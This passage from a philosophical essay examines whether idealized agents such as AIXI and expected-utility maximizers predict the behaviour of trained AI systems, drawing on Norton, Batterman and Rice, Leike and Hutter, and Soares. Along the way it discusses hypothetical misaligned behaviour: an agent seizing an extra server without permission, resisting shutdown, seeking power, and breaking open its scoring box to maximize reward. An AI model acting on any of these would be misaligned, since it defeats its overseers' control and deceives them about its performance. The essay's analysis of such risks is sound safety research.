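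The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, called parts of this a straw man. He argued that power is useful for nearly any goal or mixture of goals, and that an AI following a system of virtues or rules could also conclude that it should become more powerful. He agreed with Amodei that psychological complexity best describes current AI systems, but he thought it was a way of coping with limitations and expected it to disappear as those limitations did. His argument therefore relies on ideal-agent models as descriptions of the limit that AI systems approach as they improve.

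A commenter on Mowshowitz's post brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the pessimistic view. Yudkowsky says the number of things an AI wants makes no difference. He says pessimists talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because that case is easier to explain. One that wanted a hundred things would put nearly all its resources into whichever of them had the most slowly diminishing returns.

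His claim holds in some cases. Suppose an agent divides its resources between $x$ units of paperclips and $y$ units of staples, with utility $(1-2^{-x})+\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{1+y}\bigr)$. Each extra unit of paperclips halves the remaining shortfall from the maximum utility paperclips can provide, while the corresponding shortfall for staples shrinks more slowly. The best division puts about 19 units into paperclips when the total is 1,000 and about 39 when it is a million, with the rest going to staples. But the result depends on the shapes of the curves. If we replace the second term with $1-2^{-y/10}$, paperclips get about a tenth of the total however large it grows.

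The commenter concluded that Amodei's real mistake was to call something a hidden assumption when the pessimists had carefully argued for it. That is fair about the number of goals. But the calculation shows only that many goals reduce to one when an agent maximizes their sum. It doesn't show that trained systems do this, and Amodei doubts that they do. A persona that likes helping people, dislikes lying and has a soft spot for poetry may not add up these preferences and maximize the total.

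### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

The objections so far name features of ideal agents that trained systems lack, and a better model might remove the mismatch. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a doubt that would apply to that model too. *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of a mindset he called realism about rationality, on which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but it has no simple formula because it depends on practically everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was like fitness. He did not count AIXI as evidence against this because he considered it a brute-force approach, much as physics covers biology without being a simple and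 powerful description of it.

Ngo said that treating people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals is obviously inaccurate but predicts everyday behaviour well. He doubted that this description could be extrapolated to a much smarter agent with the same beliefs and goals. The extrapolation might work as Newtonian physics does, which remains accurate until speeds become extreme, or it might be like using a caveman's intuitions about moving objects to reason about outer space. He made a similar complaint in a transcribed conversation with Yudkowsky, questioning how heavily Yudkowsky's early writing had relied on one powerful abstraction and what Yudkowsky meant by a utility function.

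One reader answered with an analogy from astronomy. Two groups want to know how the planets move. The first is sure the rule is simple and guesses circles, while the second says nature is too complicated for rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its approach is the one that leads to the answer. The analogy explains why someone might keep working on a formal theory of agency. It is a weak defence of any present forecast, because an astronomer who relied on circles would still have mispredicted the position of Mars. Other readers denied that they held the view Ngo described, or that their research depended on it.

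Ngo says he has since changed his mind dramatically, and he now endorses something close to the realism he once criticized. More recently, he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI. Even on his new view, AIXI is not a good description of anything we are likely to build. He prefers to think of a capable agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. In a later forum exchange, he said that such coalitions and AIXI-like agents become alike only in the limit of optimality, which he places well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

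## The models as limits that capable agents approach, or standards they are measured by

Suppose Ngo is right that a coalition of subagents and an AIXI-like agent become alike only in the limit of optimality. AIXI might then be informative even if it describes nothing that anyone will build, because developers keep improving the performance of AI systems, and a limit can indicate what those systems are becoming more like. Mowshowitz relied on this idea when he expected the psychological complexity of current models to disappear along with their limitations. People who argue this way seldom specify which quantity is growing, or what is getting closer to what.

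Researchers who work with AIXI usually present it as some kind of ideal. Hutter ended his 2012 article by calling it a "gold standard for intelligent agents", which practical programs should aim for. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) wrote that AIXI "can only serve as an ideal", though it had inspired some impressive applications. In *AIXI*, a LessWrong reference page last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky and Muhia call it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". They explain that the sphere is unrealistic, but that people must be able to picture it to understand more complicated scenarios. A more recent defender of AIXI describes it as a valuable limit point for practical agents, which have limited computation.

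Remarks like these can express three claims: that real agents become more like the model as they improve, that no agent can outperform it, and that agents ought to choose as it does. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the speed of light is an upper bound on the speed of cars, but cars are not approaching it and no one thinks they ought to.

### Why improving agents might converge

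The best-known argument for convergence is about the expected-utility maximizer. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI able to modify itself would notice that inconsistent preferences waste its resources, and would therefore have a reason to replace them with a consistent utility function. But avoiding waste doesn't determine which preferences it should keep. If a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it can break the cycle by dropping any one of the three preferences. Dropping the first leaves B on top, dropping the second leaves C, and dropping the third leaves A. So even if every capable system became coherent, the systems need not have similar goals, or the goals their developers intended.

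Yudkowsky has defended a more cautious version, in which sufficiently optimized agents will *appear* coherent to us. If a powerful training process, or the system itself, has removed every harmful inconsistency it could find, a human observer who is worse at finding them is unlikely to spot one that it missed, so the system will look to that observer like an expected-utility maximizer. This seems plausible for inconsistencies that hurt the system's performance and come up often enough to matter. It doesn't extend to the harmless cycles that competition does not select against, and it doesn't settle how the system works internally.

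*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies more on how training works than on any ideal agent. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, because success requires persisting and finding ways around obstacles. This tendency could matter long before any system is close to maximizing expected utility. Refuting the argument therefore requires challenging its claims about training, not just showing that no machine can be a perfect maximizer.

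The evidence that capable agents converge on AIXI comes mainly from programs designed to approximate it. Hutter's main example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a technique from data compression, and its exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought this had finally silenced the criticism that his theory was only a theory. It does show that a working program can be derived from AIXI's formula, but not whether systems trained by quite different methods also drift towards AIXI.

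There is also a related convergence theorem, but it concerns how AIXI's method of prediction approaches the truth. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, state it for Solomonoff's predictor. If the shortest program that describes the source of the data has $K$ bits, then the predictor's total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most $K\ln\sqrt{2}$. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, so the average over the first million predictions is at most about 0.00035. The predictor converges as it receives more data, and it has unlimited computing power from the start. A real system may also predict better with more data, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

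### How a limit can mislead

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2012) distinguishes a limit property from a limit system. Both start from a sequence of systems in which some quantity grows without end. The limit property is the value that a property of these systems tends towards. The limit system is a new, imagined system in which the quantity is actually infinite. The limit system sometimes has the limit property, but not always.

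Take a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, and keep lengthening it. When the cylinder is 100 units long, the ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume is about 2.013, and as the length increases the ratio tends to 2. An infinitely long cylinder has a ratio of exactly 2, so it is a good guide to long capsules. Now take a ball of radius 1 and stretch it in one direction, so that it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid. This too turns into an infinite cylinder in the limit. But the surface area approaches $\pi^2 a$, where $a$ is half the ellipsoid's length, while the volume is $4\pi a/3$, so the ratio tends to

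$$\frac{\pi^2 a}{4\pi a/3}=\frac{3\pi}{4}\approx 2.36.$$

Using the infinite cylinder to predict the ratio for a very long ellipsoid gives an answer about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not fix the error. The cylinder has no taper, but a finite ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, and stretching it spreads the taper out without removing it.

In other cases there is no limit system. As a sphere's radius $r$ grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, $3/r$, tends to zero. But no infinite sphere has a ratio of zero, because no such sphere can exist: all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre. Even when a limit system exists, it can behave in ways that no finite system can. An infinite chain of masses joined by springs, for example, can start moving by itself, violating the conservation of energy.

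AIXI is a candidate limit system. People who ask about future AI want to know about a limit property, or more precisely about the systems approaching the limit, such as how often they resist correction as their computing power grows. A theorem about AIXI bears on this only if the limit system and the limit property agree, which needs a separate argument. Norton points out that one can always discard the limit system and keep the inexact description of the real systems, but that starting from such a description may not yield a limit system. Forecasters can also do without the limit system. For example, it would be useful to learn that systems with ten times the computing power make half as many planning errors, and this finding would not involve an infinite agent.

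Luo and Chua explain how physicists justify a limit that works. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, ignores both the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation puts these back as two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT.$$

As $a$ and $b$ go to zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. Its corrections matter little at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists know where they can trust the simpler law. Hutter's cut-down agent AIXItl has two parameters of this sort, its computation time and its maximum program length. But a language model is not a version of AIXItl, so we can't use its computing budget to measure how far it is from AIXI.

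### What a computer can approach

The limiting-case reading works best when the agent already knows its environment. Leike and Hutter show that if the environment is computable and certain to continue forever, and the agent discounts later rewards in a computable way, then a program can compute a policy whose expected reward is within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This works because distant rewards barely count. If each cycle's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the first 44 cycles carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a program that searches 44 cycles ahead is nearly optimal. With two actions and two possible responses in each cycle, it would have to consider about $3\times10^{26}$ futures, far too many to search in practice. But the limit is well behaved, like that of the capsule, because searching further ahead reliably brings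 the program closer to the best possible expected reward.

AIXI, which doesn't know its environment, is hard to treat as a limit that capable agents approach. In 2012, Hutter called its actions limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses eventually settle on them. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer can't approximate one that isn't, which would make it useless to practical research. They then show that AIXI may not be limit-computable.

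One difficulty is ties. A program might keep revising its estimates of what two actions are worth when both are worth exactly 0.5. Its estimates might be 0.49 and 0.51, then 0.502 and 0.499, then 0.4998 and 0.5001. The estimates converge on the true values, but the action with the higher estimate keeps changing, so the program's choice may never settle. Picking either action would be harmless, but the program can't establish that they are tied.

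Leike and Hutter summarize their result as showing that AIXI is not limit computable, but their detailed results are narrower. The proof covers AIXI with an infinite, discounted life and Hutter's original way of adding up rewards, on a universal machine chosen for the proof. For the finite-lived agent in Hutter's one-line formula, they show that computing its choices is at least as hard as the halting problem (telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), again on a particular machine, and at most one level harder than limit computable. Hutter's 2012 statement is therefore neither proved nor refuted. For any single fixed lifetime it is trivially true, because the best policy is a finite table and some program prints it, though no one could say which program. The question is interesting only when one program has to work for every lifetime.

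A program can avoid the problem of ties by keeping its current choice unless another action looks better by more than some margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, it stops switching, and the action it ends up with is worth almost as much as the best one. Leike and Hutter prove that a limit-computable agent can stay within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's expected reward if the rewards are summed in the way they recommend. The margin can even shrink to zero over time. AIXI is therefore an ideal that computation can approach, but only in a weak sense. On some universal machines, even the nearly optimal policies are as hard to compute as the halting problem, so no one can know how close a given program has come.

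No program can match AIXI exactly, whichever universal machine one uses. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that some program does. They construct an environment that runs a copy of this program and gives the agent no reward for as long as it does what the program would do. Once the agent deviates, it earns the maximum reward in every later cycle. The environment is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. As AIXI keeps earning nothing, it learns to expect no reward from its own policy, while the hypothesis that deviating brings reward keeps some weight. AIXI must eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program matches it.

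One can build the same trap for any deterministic program, however capable. The program would never get any reward in its own trap, whereas AIXI would eventually escape. A system with more computing power can escape the traps built for smaller systems, but one can always build a new trap for it. So no deterministic program is close to AIXI in *every* environment. It can still be close on a weighted average, because a trap that contains a copy of a large AI system takes a long program to describe and so gets very little weight. The claim that AI systems approach AIXI must therefore be about some range of environments. The range that matters is the one in which people will use these systems, and AIXI's weights were not chosen to reflect it.

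### Nearly the same reward, different conduct

All these results measure closeness to the ideal agent by expected reward. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on closeness in behavior, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose an agent chooses every day between an action worth 1.00 and one worth 0.99. If it always takes the second, it loses 1% of the available reward but never acts as the ideal agent would.

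Suppose the better action is to finish a job after taking over an extra server without permission, and the worse one is to finish it slightly later on the server provided. The ideal agent takes the extra server every time. An agent guaranteed to come within 2% of the ideal may always take it, never take it, or decide by tossing a coin. The theorem about the ideal agent is correct, but it doesn't show which of these a real system will do. If the guarantee improved to within 0.5%, the agent could no longer refuse every day.

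A nearly optimal agent must act as the ideal agent would only where doing otherwise would lose more reward than its margin of error allows. Every such agent will avoid an action that forfeits half of all future reward, for example. So someone who reads the ideal agent as a limit, and predicts that capable systems will behave in some dangerous way, should estimate how much reward a system would lose by refraining. Proofs that an action is optimal usually omit this estimate. The ideal model can also understate the danger, since a system within 1% of the ideal may do harmful things that the ideal agent never would.

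Some theorems avoid this difficulty because they apply directly to imperfect agents. Levine's survey reported one by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, on recovering a world model from the policy of an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals. Their paper, *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), allows the agent a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal in the family, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The theorem then bounds the error in the world model recovered from that agent, without assuming an infinitely capable one. The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only single-step goals.

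Researchers can test whether a given trained system meets the condition, at least over a sample of goals, which makes the theorem easier to apply than most results about AIXI. But the theorem also relies on idealized assumptions. The agent fully observes the state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, so it can never do permanent damage.

### The anvil problem

Real agents can do permanent damage, including to themselves. The anvil problem is the worry that an agent modelled on AIXI would willingly drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because it does not recognize that it runs on a computer. The problem comes from the Cartesian boundary, which places the agent's computation outside the world it acts on.

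The standard statement of the broader problem is *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to affect. Alexei acts on the game from outside, through a controller, and can in principle hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world because she is smaller than it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, and other things can change how she thinks. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the usual theory of rational agents was made for Alexei, and that several of its basic notions, such as what it means to consider an action one won't take, become unclear for Emmy.

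More computing power does not necessarily remove the risk. Suppose a robot is controlled by a computer in the corner of the room, with an anvil on the shelf above it. On one hypothesis, pushing the anvil off the shelf makes a loud noise, and observations and rewards continue as before. On another, they all stop. Both hypotheses fit everything the robot has observed, because the anvil has never fallen. AIXI would weight the two by the lengths of their programs. A better approximation to AIXI would calculate those weights more accurately but would not change them. If they favour the harmless noise, a faster computer makes the robot reach the wrong conclusion more reliably.

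The robot might have watched other computers get crushed and stop working. An agent that knew its mind was inside the computer in the corner would conclude that it would stop working too if that computer were crushed. But AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as an input from outside the world. Even if it discovers that the computer in the corner is calculating exactly the actions it chooses, it already has a simpler account of where those actions come from, so it need not conclude that they depend on the computer.

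In Norton's terms, agents with more and more computing power form a sequence, from one running on a phone to one running on a data centre to one running on a computer the size of a planet. AIXI is the supposed limit of this sequence. A heavy enough anvil could damage any agent in the sequence but not AIXI. This vulnerability is like the ellipsoid's taper, which every member of the sequence has and the limit system lacks. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to very powerful systems on questions about self-protection, tampering and shutdown, even if it is an excellent guide to how well they would play an unfamiliar video game.

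AIXI's defenders accept that it isn't embedded in its world but doubt that this matters much. One reply is that an agent could learn from minor damage. If someone tampers with a robot and its arm sometimes does something other than what it chose, the robot can learn that the world interferes with its actions, and it may become careful before an anvil falls on it. Another reply is that people believed for thousands of years that the mind was separate from the body, and they survived, perhaps because evolution had given them pain. Standard training doesn't specifically address embeddedness either, yet many people expect it to produce very capable agents.

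Given these replies, a modest repair would probably be enough for most practical purposes. But the replies also support the point about limits. Pain is an extra mechanism that evolution supplied, and an animal without it would not have developed it by planning better. Learning from small injuries works only if they come before large ones. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what happens to computers when heavy objects fall on them, and about the fact that language models run on computers. This may make them more careful than AIXI would be, but only because they differ from AIXI in this respect.

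How AIXI treats its own end depends on seemingly minor details of its definition. Some of its hypotheses describe worlds that end, meaning that they stop producing observations. Leike and Hutter describe a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The second earns a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever with no further rewards. Under Hutter's original way of adding up rewards, the agent chooses the second action, because rewards count only in histories that never end. His one-line formula similarly includes only programs that keep producing observations up to the agent's last cycle. Leike and Hutter recommend counting every reward the agent receives, which makes it choose the first action.

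In one version of AIXI, the end of the world is equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in this version, the agent has no reason to seek its own end and usually has a reason to avoid it. Shifting the whole scale down, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, would make the end the best possible outcome. In a world that can't end, the same shift would not change what the agent does. So some versions of AIXI would try to survive and others would not, and intelligence and computing power don't determine which version a real system would approach.

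Mathematicians have solved one of the problems with this boundary. AIXI can't include a copy of itself among its hypotheses, so it can't properly model a world that contains another AIXI. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a large, limit computable class of hypotheses that does include the agents that reason with it. His agents use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. In any unknown computable environment with several such agents, they converge on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The result concerns how agents predict one another's behaviour and doesn't cover physical threats to an agent, such as a falling anvil.

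### AIXI as a standard of performance

None of this counts against AIXI as a measure of how well an agent could do. A runner can compare her time with the world record even if she is not going to approach it. The measure comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who developed it with Hutter and investigated it in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. They began from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to perform well in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

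$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5. An agent that expects 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.116. An agent with these two values swapped scores about 0.041. AIXI has the highest possible score.

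AIXI has the highest score because the measure and the agent use the same weights. The bound therefore applies to the weighted total, not to each environment separately. A dedicated chess program will beat a newly started AIXI at chess, since AIXI has to discover the rules first. Yudkowsky and Muhia make the stronger claim that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilization could. That may be a fair description of AIXI with sensible weights and plenty of experience, but it doesn't follow from the score, and an unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI behave very stupidly.

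Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal (no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some) doesn't depend on a weighted total. But Leike showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses the same button, so Hutter's result, though correct, doesn't set AIXI apart from any other agent. If a rival acts differently from a given agent at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point and from then on gives the maximum reward to whichever does what the given agent does and nothing to the other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

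Researchers have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on the choice of weights, and the main candidate is weak asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if its average shortfall from the best achievable value disappears over time, in every environment $\nu$ in the class:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_k)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_k)\bigr)\to 0,$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened to the agent before cycle $k$, $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the most it could still expect from there, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is what it does expect. AIXI fails this test because it explores too little. It learns what its own policy earns, but it generally doesn't learn what it would have earned from actions it never tries. If it wrongly believes that a door leads somewhere terrible, it may never open the door and so never find out.

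BayesExp, an agent devised by Tor Lattimore, does pass, provided its discounting doesn't make it look too far ahead. It estimates how much it could learn by exploring. If that exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for a while. Otherwise it takes the action that AIXI would take. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version that also passes. There are thus at least two candidates for an ideal that real agents could approach, AIXI and BayesExp, and they differ in how much risk they take to gain knowledge. Saying that agents ought to choose as AIXI does means taking a position on how much of that risk is justified, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

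BayesExp's guarantee compares the agent with the best that is still possible after what has already happened. Oddly, an agent that explores by dropping an anvil on its own computer, and can never earn anything again, has no shortfall from then on, because nothing it could do would earn more.

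## The models as minimal models or as solutions in principle

An agent that has dropped an anvil on its own computer has gone badly wrong, even if no action still available to it would earn more reward. Such cases need not trouble someone who reads AIXI as a minimal model and thinks the computer it runs on makes no difference to the behaviour in question. They also need not trouble someone who reads AIXI as a solution in principle, because on that reading it doesn't describe any existing system.

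People often conflate these readings because either one answers the complaint that no machine could run AIXI. But treating AIXI as a minimal model involves a strong claim about real systems, which treating it as a solution in principle does not. Someone who defends AIXI as a solution in principle therefore needs a further argument before using it to explain why a chatbot lied to its user.

### What a model can leave out

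The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a test for what a minimal model may omit. According to Rice's (2018) *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, a causal factor makes a difference to a phenomenon if removing it from a correct causal model stops the model from entailing the phenomenon. Modellers can drop any other factor or replace it with a falsehood.

Strevens's example is a derivation of Boyle's law that falsely assumes gas molecules never collide. The simplest version has identical molecules moving back and forth along a tube of length $L$. A molecule of mass $m$ and speed $v$ hits the right-hand wall once every $2L/v$ seconds and delivers a momentum of $2mv$ each time, so its average force on the wall is $mv^2/L$. If we halve the length of the tube, the force doubles, as Boyle's law requires. If the molecules do collide, two identical molecules that meet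 head-on swap velocities, so the wall receives the same impacts as if they had passed through each other, and the average force on it is unchanged.

This works only while the molecules are tiny. If each has diameter $d$, then $N$ of them push on the wall as if the tube had length $L-Nd$. When the molecules fill 1% of the tube, the pressure is about 1% higher than the collision-free model predicts, and when they fill half of it, the pressure is twice as high. So collisions don't matter to the approximate law at low pressure, but they matter a lot at high pressure. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics*, a blog post that uses the same example, explains that a factor can change a quantity's exact value without changing its approximate value, and that a theory of the approximate value is better if it leaves that factor out.

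Someone who reads the expected-utility maximizer as a minimal model treats its perfect consistency like the missing collisions between molecules in the ideal gas model. Real agents have inconsistent preferences, but on this reading the inconsistencies don't affect whether a capable agent will, for example, gather resources. Whether that is true depends heavily on how precisely we state the behaviour. Many changes to the agent would falsify "the agent will take over this server on Tuesday" but may leave "the agent will gather resources at some point" true.

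Rice doubts that modellers can usually separate the false parts of a model from the accurate parts that do the explaining. Physicists who explain why water boils often assume infinitely many particles, because the mathematics of a finite system doesn't contain the sharp change they want to explain. That assumption distorts the process that causes boiling, so nobody can defend it as a falsehood about something irrelevant. AIXI's unlimited computing power looks more like the assumption of infinitely many particles than like the missing collisions. It affects how AIXI learns, plans and weighs its hypotheses, and removing it leaves no accurate part of the model.

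### Why different systems behave alike

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that minimal models explain by sharing the right features with real systems. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a crude model of a fluid in which points move around a hexagonal grid, one space at a time, in any of six directions. When points meet and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids are nothing like this, yet averaging over many points reproduces the parabolic flow profile of a liquid in a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

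Fluids with very different molecules also flow this way, and Batterman and Rice want to know why the differences don't matter. Physicists can find out by renormalization, a technique in which they replace small blocks of a system with their averages and repeat this at larger and larger scales. Systems that end up the same after enough averaging belong to one universality class. The details that distinguished them at the start can't have mattered to their large-scale behaviour. For fluids, the features that do matter are local interactions, the conservation of some quantities, and a certain symmetry.

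A similar procedure works on random numbers. A coin toss gives +1 or −1. We add two such numbers, divide by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the spread the same, treat the result as a new kind of random number, and repeat. Excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution is from a bell curve, is 0 for the bell curve and −2 for the coin. Each round halves it, so after ten rounds it is about −0.002. For the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, measured from its average, it starts at 6 and falls to about 0.006. The procedure leads to a bell curve whether the numbers come from the coin or the atom, because both have finite spread. Some distributions produce extreme values so often that their spread is infinite, and for them the procedure never settles on a bell curve.

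This approach could in principle justify an ideal-agent model that looks nothing like a trained system. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* argues that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system whenever both are in the same universality class. But AI researchers have no established counterpart of renormalization for agents. Such an operation would have to turn AIXI and a language model into the same thing while preserving the behaviour in question.

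Marc Lange's 2015 reply to Batterman and Rice, *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, raises three objections. First, if membership of the same class lets the lattice gas explain the behaviour of water, it should also let water explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, but scientists never offer such explanations. Second, membership of the class is a feature that the model and the water share, so the account threatens to turn into the view it was meant to replace. Third, Batterman and Rice demand too much when they require a model's user to explain why different fluids share the features they do, because an explanation that appeals to a symmetry can be complete without explaining the symmetry.

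*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange misunderstands what they want to explain. They want to explain a pattern that many different systems exhibit, so they don't hold that the lattice gas explains the water or that the water explains the lattice gas. They also need to explain why the details are irrelevant, because otherwise the resemblance between the model and the water might be a coincidence, and an engineer wouldn't know how far to trust the model.

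This answers the objection about asymmetry well. Lange's point about class membership matters more for AI, because people in that debate usually want to know about particular systems. A forecaster may have an excellent explanation of why every agent in some class resists shutdown. To apply it to a particular language model, she still has to show that the model belongs to that class, and no theorem about AIXI can establish that fact about the model.

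### What a defender would have to show

Strevens disagrees with Batterman and Rice about why minimal models explain, but their accounts require similar evidence from anyone who reads an ideal agent as a minimal model. She has to name the behaviour, because a factor can be irrelevant to one kind of behaviour and crucial to another. She also has to name the factors she keeps and show that varying everything else leaves the behaviour unchanged.

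A toy agent shows how the assumption of unlimited foresight can be harmless in a minimal model. At each step the agent can do its job, which earns 1, or work on a better tool. The tool takes two steps to build, and after that every step of work earns 3. If the agent looks $h$ steps ahead, it expects $h$ from working throughout and $3(h-2)$ from building the tool first, so it builds the tool whenever $h$ is greater than 3. The behaviour to be explained is building the tool, and the factors the model keeps are the rewards and the planning. Assuming unlimited foresight is as harmless here as assuming that molecules never collide in a model of a gas, provided the real agent looks at least 4 steps ahead, because it then makes the same choice as one that looks a million steps ahead.

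Suppose the agent also dislikes doing things that nobody asked for, and counts building the tool as a loss of 10. It then builds the tool only if $3(h-2)-10>h$, or $h>8$, so enough foresight still outweighs the dislike. But if the agent has a rule against unrequested work, and checks the rule before it compares any rewards, no amount of foresight will make it build the tool. A defender could write the rule into the agent's utilities as an enormous penalty, but the behaviour would then depend on exactly what the agent values, and we couldn't predict it just from knowing that the agent plans ahead.

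It's also hard to vary a factor that nobody has thought of. Nate Soares gave an example in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of AI safety. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which generates designs and selects the best, to create an oscillating circuit. One design didn't use the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design on a simulated board wouldn't have revealed this unless the simulation included tracks that pick up radio signals. Most engineers would have left that out of a minimal model of a circuit.

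Proponents of ideal-agent models have done some of what the reading requires. Mowshowitz names a behaviour, seeking power, and varies the agent's goal. Yudkowsky varies the number of goals. Both keep the assumption that the agent chooses its acts by how well they serve its goals, which Amodei doubts is true of trained systems.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues on recovering world models comes closest. It covers every agent that succeeds often enough at many multi-step goals in an environment of a certain kind, however the agent works internally. The proof therefore serves the same purpose as a series of experiments on different architectures. But its conclusion concerns the information in an agent's policy, and doesn't imply that the agent will resist shutdown or gather resources. For such dangerous behaviour, it is hard to find a proponent who has stated all three parts of the case,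 let alone established them.

Rohwer and Rice leave room for a more modest aim. They hold that a model can be explanatory, meaning that it helps answer a why-question, without being an explanation of what happened in any real system. For example, many people find it puzzling that a machine with no survival instinct would resist being switched off. A model of an ideal agent removes the puzzle by showing that the agent would resist because it can't finish its task once it is off. The model doesn't show whether any given machine that resists does so for that reason.

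### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Soares used idealized agents differently. MIRI chose its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much simpler, for instance if programmers had vast computing power and wanted the AI to do only one easily described thing. He cited the history of computer chess in support of this method.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but part of his argument was that no machine could ever play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows from the last by necessity, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

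In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play perfect chess. His method is easier to follow in a smaller game, in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones can take them all and win. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four can take one, leaving the opponent with three, and so wins. By working backwards like this, a program can label every position as won or lost and, from any won position, move to one that is lost for the opponent. Chess also has a finite number of possible games, because its rules prevent endless games, so the same procedure works there, with draws as a third label.

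No computer could finish the search for chess, but the method shows where Poe went wrong. The machine doesn't need the next move to follow from the last one, because it can check every move and every reply. Shannon also suggested a practical version, which stops the search partway and scores each position by counting the pieces. Later programmers found that a program can skip much of the search. For example, once it has found a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it needn't look for other replies to that move. In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without searching the full tree of possible games.

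Soares concluded that someone who couldn't say how to solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter was probably not ready to design a practical solution. He divided the open problems in AI into those we can solve in principle but not in practice, and those we couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power. MIRI worked on the second kind.

AIXI belongs to the first group. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. We know how to write a program that would get very good at answering, given enough computing power. Soares described this program as essentially a bounded version of AIXI. The box has to be indestructible because the program's only goal is a high score. If it could break the box open and make it always output the highest score, it very likely would.

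Soares's example from the second group is writing a program whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program would run on a Jupiter-sized computer with internet access and control of robotic factories and laboratories, and "diamond" means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares said nobody knew how to write this program.

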